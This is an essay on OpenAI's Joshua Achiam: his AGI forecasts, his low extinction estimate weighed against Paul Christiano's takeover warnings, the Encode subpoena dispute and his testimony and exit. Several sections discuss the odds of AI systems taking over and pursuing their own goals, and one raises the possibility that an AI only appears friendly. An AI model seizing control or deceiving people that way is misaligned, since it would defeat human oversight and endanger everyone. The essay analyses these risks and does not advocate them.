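In the April 2023 post, he did not say which "physical grounds" largely ruled out a hard takeoff. He returned to physics in Achiam and Jaffee (2026), *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*, an interview posted on 4 August by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). According to a third-party summary, *Lessons from Joshua Achiam*, he conjectured that intelligence has a ceiling because a given amount of energy and space can support only so much computation. He could not say how far below the ceiling today's systems are,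 and he wanted a mathematical model before forecasting timing with confidence. But a ceiling prevents a hard takeoff only if it is close to today's systems. If Achiam had this limit in mind in 2023, he was too confident. He may instead have been thinking of the time it takes to build chips or run experiments, which would be a better argument.

### A shorter timeline

In February 2026, Achiam, OpenAI's new chief futurist, wrote in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* that the agricultural revolution had taken millennia, the industrial revolution centuries and the internet revolution decades. He said the "intelligence revolution" was "poised to transform the world over just a few years".

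That month, in the talk that OpenAI transcribed, he said that AGI "might not differ that much" from existing AI. He used the definition in OpenAI's charter, under which AGI can do most of the economically valuable work that people do. He discussed three shortcomings that people in the field point to: AI was still worse than people at a long tail of tasks, could not reliably work alone for long enough, and was poor at learning from a few examples. He thought researchers were on course to fix all three, and cited METR's seven-month doubling as evidence on task length. "Within a couple of years," he said, people would look back and agree that AI had crossed the threshold, though they might not be able to say when.

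By August he may have thought even that was slow. The a16z interview is subtitled "Did We Already Reach AGI?", and a16z writes in its introduction that he believes society may already have entered an AGI era without fully noticing, and that the biggest changes may come gradually. These are a16z's words, but they fit what he said in February.

His timeline shortened. In November 2022 he thought the groundwork would take another decade, which would have left a little under seven years by February 2026, but by then he spoke of a couple of years. This does not contradict his earlier forecast, because 2028 is well "within two decades" of 2022. Part of the change may come from what he counted as AGI. In the February talk he gave the charter's demanding definition, then said AI was "pretty close" to what people would once have called AGI, which is an easier standard to meet.

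### One in a million

Achiam put the probability that everyone would be dead within ten years at "extremely small (1e-6)", or one in a million. Mowshowitz quoted this estimate without a date but took the ten years to end in 2032, which puts the statement in 2022. Achiam also said that the probability of everyone being dead within a hundred years was "much less than 100%".

To see what one in a million requires, split the path to extinction into three steps:

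P(everyone dead) = P(AGI within the decade) × P(takeover, given AGI) × P(everyone dies, given takeover)

Suppose the probability of AGI within the decade is 0.3 and the probability that a takeover would kill everyone is 0.1. To keep the risk of extinction below one in a million, the chance of a takeover, given AGI, must then be below 0.000001 / 0.03, or about 1 in 30,000. Someone who thinks AGI is unlikely and extinction very hard to bring about might use 0.05 and 0.01 instead, which raises the limit to 1 in 500. If AGI by 2032 is close to certain and the last probability stays at 0.1, the limit falls to 1 in 100,000. The limits should all be lower still, because the one in a million also has to cover nuclear war, engineered diseases and every other possible cause of extinction.

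A commenter on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, asked Achiam why his estimate was so low. The commenter listed four possible reasons: AGI would not arrive by 2032, systems powerful enough to take over would come later, misalignment would never get as bad as a takeover, or a takeover would leave survivors. The commenter thought a successful takeover would probably leave some people alive but could well kill billions, so preferred to ask for the chance of a violent takeover if AGI arrived by 2032.

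In the posts that Mowshowitz collected, Achiam did not answer this directly. He could not have relied much on AGI arriving late, because he expected it within two decades and a fair share of that probability must fall before 2032. His thread suggests that he instead thought a takeover was unlikely. He argued that an AI would do better to please people than to kill them, and he expected training on human text to bias AGI towards human values. He admitted that he needed to write a fuller account and "probably" owed readers a blog post on deception, which matters because his argument would fail if an AI only appeared friendly.

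Mowshowitz's main objection was that Achiam could not be so sure his whole picture of AI was right. Even if Achiam gave himself a 99% chance of being right, and the risk was zero in that case, a 1% risk if he was wrong would make the total 1 in 10,000, a hundred times his estimate. To reach one in a million with the same 1% risk if he was wrong, he would need to be 99.99% sure of his picture, and the forecasts he made in the same thread were far less reliable than that. Mowshowitz did allow that the number was "less crazy" because it covered only people being physically dead by 2032. Achiam's estimate could be correct even if the world was by then irreversibly on course for extinction.

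The estimate for a hundred years is very vague, since 50% would also count as much less than 100%. Mowshowitz remarked that it did not rule out his own estimate.

Achiam was harsher about a third probability, saying that anyone who put the chance of AGI "immediately and intentionally" killing everyone at 5 to 10% or more was "absolutely not thinking clearly". That scenario excludes accidents, slow loss of control and deaths caused as a side effect, so a person could agree with him and still be very worried about AI. Mowshowitz also reasonably objected that a 5% estimate under someone else's definition of AGI does not prove muddled thinking.

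### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026. In a lecture in Toronto that November, he warned of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, and put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). A week later, speaking as a private citizen in an interview, he said that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In the same interview, he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

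By takeover Christiano meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and that people would be powerless to stop them. He thought many people might well die, but considered it possible that they would not. Extinction is a different event, so his 50% estimate does not directly contradict Achiam's one in a million, but the difference in definitions cannot explain the whole gap. If a takeover by 2029 has a 50% probability, Achiam's number can be right only if the chance that it kills everyone by 2032 is below 1 in 500,000. Christiano's warning is one expert's judgement, made four years after Achiam's estimate and with much more evidence about how fast AI would advance.

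Achiam gave no new risk estimate in his February 2026 statements, and the summaries of the a16z interview mention none. His shorter timeline makes his old estimate harder to defend. If he had put the probability of AGI by 2032 at 0.3 and now thought it nearly certain, he would have to more than triple his risk estimate or find new reasons to think a takeover unlikely.

### What so few forecasts can show

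Achiam has made few forecasts. Most come from the same thread, and they rest on the same expectation of gradual change, so they do not amount to many independent tests. They do show that he expected AGI to take longer than he now thinks it will. For comparison, the forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gave a forecast that anyone can score, with a median of 24 hours for METR's longest time horizon at the end of 2026 and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The latest result, about a working week, is close to that upper figure. Achiam gave no such ranges, so readers cannot tell how surprised he should have been.

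Waiting until 2032 won't do much to test Achiam's one-in-a-million estimate either. Suppose a pessimist had given a 10% chance that everyone would be dead by then. If people are still alive, that outcome had a probability of 0.9 under the pessimist's estimate and almost 1 under Achiam's, so it shifts the odds between them by only 10 to 9 in his favour.

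## What he did inside OpenAI: the mission job, the Encode dissent and his exit

Sam Altman announced Achiam's appointment as head of mission alignment on 25 September 2024, the day that OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, resigned. The chief research officer and a vice president of research left with her. The company was also planning to free itself from the nonprofit that controlled it, according to *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* (Hetzner, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, had recently told Fortune that half of OpenAI's safety staff had left within months.

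### What the job was

Achiam's team of six or seven people mainly explained and promoted the mission. OpenAI described the team as "a support function" to help employees and the public understand the mission and the effects of AI, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* (2026). Achiam said in 2025 that he had been describing his role as something like a "public advocate". Citing foreign press reports, Qin wrote that Achiam also worked with senior executives, including Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, on government regulation that would fit the mission. Achiam's title sounded like a technical post, and Mowshowitz at first took it for one.

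Lü Qian (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, said that Achiam lost the right to review new products before launch when the team closed. Lü gave no source for this, and it does not fit OpenAI's description of the team as a support function. The board's safety and security committee could ask for delays. Its chair, Zico Kolter, later testified that it had formally done so twice, as Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in a live blog for The Verge. He said that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, in teams that trained, tested and monitored the models.

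### The Encode subpoenas

Achiam's best-known act in the job arose from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit origins. Musk had co-founded the company and left its board in 2018. OpenAI countersued, accusing him of harassment. Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, supported some of Musk's arguments in an amicus brief, a statement an outsider files to help the court. Encode was also campaigning for SB 53, a California bill to make large AI developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

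*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August 2025, one on Encode and one on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

Mowshowitz reproduced the list of nine requests in *OpenAI #15* (2025). Five concerned possible links with Musk or, in some cases, with Meta or another AI safety nonprofit. A sixth concerned bids to buy OpenAI. In the other three, which went much further, OpenAI asked for the names of all Encode's funders, with dates and amounts, for every document about OpenAI's own governance, and for every document and message about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". Calvin said this covered his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He objected and handed over nothing, and he said OpenAI never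 replied.

The San Francisco Standard reported on the subpoenas in September, but its account suggested that OpenAI was only looking for ties to rival billionaires. Calvin did not disclose the rest until Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 53, because he did not want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from the bill. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that he decided to speak out partly because of a LinkedIn post in which Lehane wrote that OpenAI "worked to improve" the bill. During negotiations over the bill, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined international schemes such as the EU's code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from much of the law. On 10 October he published the whole story and accused the company of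 using Musk as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

### Achiam's reply

Achiam answered the same day. He wrote that he was possibly risking his whole career and that "this doesn't seem great". He said he was speaking for himself and set aside his opinion of SB 53, but he thought whistleblower protections were important and commended Calvin for speaking up.

Achiam compared the affair with what he called OpenAI's most significant crisis, when Kokotajlo exposed agreements in 2024 that barred departing employees from criticising the company under threat of losing their equity. Achiam called Kokotajlo "genuinely heroic" and said that colleagues had reassured him at the time by rushing to correct the mistake. He concluded that OpenAI could lose people's trust if it even seemed to put "the little guy in our crosshairs".

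He conceded that Musk was "certainly out to get us" and had extensive reach, and that OpenAI had the expertise and a rational interest in helping to shape AI laws. But he said the company could fight Musk over things already public, and had many productive ways to engage with a bill like SB 53. He said OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He thought people come to misuse power through many small, borderline choices that nobody resists, and he meant his thread as resistance.

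Achiam's protest was limited. He blamed no one by name, did not ask OpenAI to withdraw the subpoenas, and called his colleagues the most compassionate people he had ever met. He also didn't say whether he had objected internally first. Still, the thread could have ended his career at OpenAI, while posting an opinion about human extinction carries little risk. Mowshowitz, who had disputed his views at length the year before, said everyone owed him "a large debt of gratitude" and that he was obviously taking a risk.

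### Kwon's defence

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas. He said Encode had been one of the first outside groups to file in support of Musk, had not fully disclosed its funding, and might be working with OpenAI's competitors. He argued that because Encode had chosen to enter the case, it should expect the usual legal process. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only suggested ways to harmonise the bill with other standards. As for the deputy, he said that many deputies serve papers part-time and that someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

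Kwon posted the nine requests himself to show what OpenAI wanted. When readers pointed to the demand for everything about SB 53, he answered that lawyers normally start by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, objected to how much information OpenAI demanded. He and his organisation had also received subpoenas, although neither had taken part in Musk's case. He wrote that if OpenAI had merely asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish", but it had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee with whom the group had discussed OpenAI's restructuring. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* (2025), Johnston linked the timing of the subpoenas to the upcoming decision by California and Delaware regulators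 on that restructuring. Kwon replied that the Midas Project was new and had campaigned on Musk's side of the question, and that OpenAI's subpoena to Johnston did not mention SB 53.

Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, examined Kwon's argument in more detail. He accepted that the harassment claim gave OpenAI a right to relevant evidence about Musk if it asked narrowly and with good reason. But he said that nonprofits often file amicus briefs and that companies very rarely subpoena them for it. Encode's brief already included information about its funding. Page also knew of three subpoenaed groups, including the Midas Project, that had filed no brief. Those groups and Encode had all campaigned against the restructuring and publicly criticised Musk. Page had worked with several of them on an open letter, so he was not neutral, but anyone could check most of these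 points.

Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for twenty years, had never heard of a company behaving this way, but he thought OpenAI might simply have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Richard Ngo, Achiam's former colleague, thought Lee's talk of scorched-earth tactics was "extremely hyperbolic".

Achiam's criticism is sound under either explanation. OpenAI had reason to ask who was helping Musk, but it did not need every message a small nonprofit had sent about a state law. Kwon's point about opening demands may explain the wording, but Encode still had to find lawyers and answer the demand while the legislature was considering the bill.

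Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, did not apologise. He said that the company had made no mistake, that the time for gathering evidence had closed, and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. In 2024, by contrast, Achiam had taken comfort from how quickly the company admitted its mistake over departing employees.

### Defending the restructuring

On 30 October, less than three weeks after the thread, Achiam appeared with Kwon at an online event to explain the restructuring that OpenAI had just completed and that the subpoenaed groups had opposed. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about $130 billion of equity in the commercial arm. The commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a stated public purpose against profit, and the Foundation would continue to oversee it. Kwon said the new structure would make it easier to raise money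 for computing power. Achiam said the Foundation could start paying sooner for work on curing diseases and helping society withstand the effects of AI.

According to OpenAI's write-up of the event, he added, "Critics think we're not sincere, but we are in fact totally sincere." This addressed doubts about sincerity but not objections to the conversion itself, such as Mowshowitz's that it would strip the nonprofit of most of its control and much of its financial stake.

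His appearance shows that OpenAI still trusted him to speak for it in public, so he had not suffered the consequences he feared, at least not immediately. His motives are less clear from it. He could have believed that OpenAI was basically good and had made a mistake, or he could have felt he had made his point and wanted to keep his job.

### From mission alignment to chief futurist

OpenAI had disbanded the team by February 2026. It told reporters that the team's members would do similar work elsewhere in the company, as Çıtak (2026) noted on the technology site Dataconomy. In 2024 OpenAI had also dissolved its superalignment team, a separate safety team that worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of that group's research.

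Achiam became chief futurist, with one named colleague, Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the US national laboratories and the intelligence community. Achiam wrote in the newsletter of OpenAI's global affairs department that the two would study how AI might change science, the economy and relations between states, and share what they learned with scientists and policymakers. One of their subjects was test-time compute, the extra computing power that lets a model think for longer and give a better answer. He suggested that if money can buy better answers this way, that could affect competition between companies and between nations.

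He had also co-written a paper on international security with Pruet and other OpenAI staff. In the same newsletter, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, summarised its argument that experts disagree so widely about how fast AI will advance that the uncertainty is itself dangerous, because governments working from different forecasts may misjudge one another. Baker added that waiting for better evidence is also risky, since competitors learn by using the technology in the meantime.

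Lü called the new post a nominal one that took Achiam away from the safety of actual products. It carried no obvious authority, but by OpenAI's account the old one hadn't either. The bigger loss may have been a team whose leader thought criticising the company in public was part of his job. The change came four months after the Encode thread, but the timing alone doesn't show that the thread led to it.

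### "Never stop being a jackass for safety"

Musk's lawsuit reached trial in Oakland in the spring. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and wanted the court to remove both men. Achiam testified for OpenAI on 13 May, the last day of evidence on whether the defendants were liable.

Achiam described a February 2018 staff meeting of 50 or 60 people at which Musk explained why he was leaving the board. Musk said that Tesla would be competing with OpenAI for engineers. He also worried that Google's DeepMind would reach AGI first, and Achiam understood that he wanted to race for it. Achiam told him that this was unsafe. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), Achiam testified that the argument grew tense and that Musk "snapped and called me a jackass". He explained that nobody knew at the time whether an AI left running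 overnight might be clever enough by morning to take over the world, or whether that was science fiction.

At the next staff meeting Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, gave Achiam a small golden jackass trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Musk had earlier denied calling anyone a jackass, but conceded that he might have said "don't be a jackass". OpenAI's lawyers brought the trophy to court, but Musk's lawyers objected to it and the jury never saw it. The trophy supports Achiam's version, since colleagues are unlikely to have had it made if nothing like it had happened. It also makes the incident the best evidence that his worry about careless AGI development goes back to his first months at the company.

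Achiam went on to say that Altman and Brockman worked unbelievably hard and that OpenAI was deeply committed to safety, according to Local News Matters (2026), a Bay Area news site. Musk's lawyer then asked about his shares, and reporters in the room gave different figures. Local News Matters reported that he agreed his equity was worth more than $10 million, while KTVU put it at more than $50 million. Lopatto and Field wrote that he held millions of dollars' worth and had already sold shares for more than $10 million.

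Musk was asking for as much as $134 billion from the defendants, so Achiam had a personal interest in the result. He had also spent most of his working life among these people and had said for years that he believed in their work. Money, loyalty and conviction would all have led him to give the same testimony, so nobody can tell from it which mattered most. The Encode thread is more informative because he had a financial reason to keep quiet. Even there, loyalty and conviction are hard to separate, since he argued that OpenAI would do better by behaving well.

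On 18 May the jury decided in under two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had kept to its mission.

### His departure

Seven weeks later, on 7 July, Achiam announced that he would leave on the 24th. He said he had no particular reason, but had been thinking about it for a long time and the moment felt right. Now that the world had glimpsed what AI could do, he said, he could work for the mission outside a frontier laboratory as well as inside one. He added that everything was at stake in the choices people made about AGI and superintelligence, and ended with a dedication to safe AGI.

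Lü saw Achiam's departure as another loss for the company's safety faction as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. Axios reported that the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had also left, and that the teams responsible for aligning the strongest models were going through a messy reorganisation. One of its unnamed sources described the wider run of executive departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. None of this shows why Achiam in particular left. His own account deserves some weight, but we would expect a friendly farewell from almost anyone leaving on decent terms, and if he kept his shares he still had a financial interest in OpenAI's success.

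He did not say where he was going next. Within weeks he had given the a16z interview about whether AGI had already arrived and was posting about AI cyberweapons, continuing in public much of what he had done as chief futurist.
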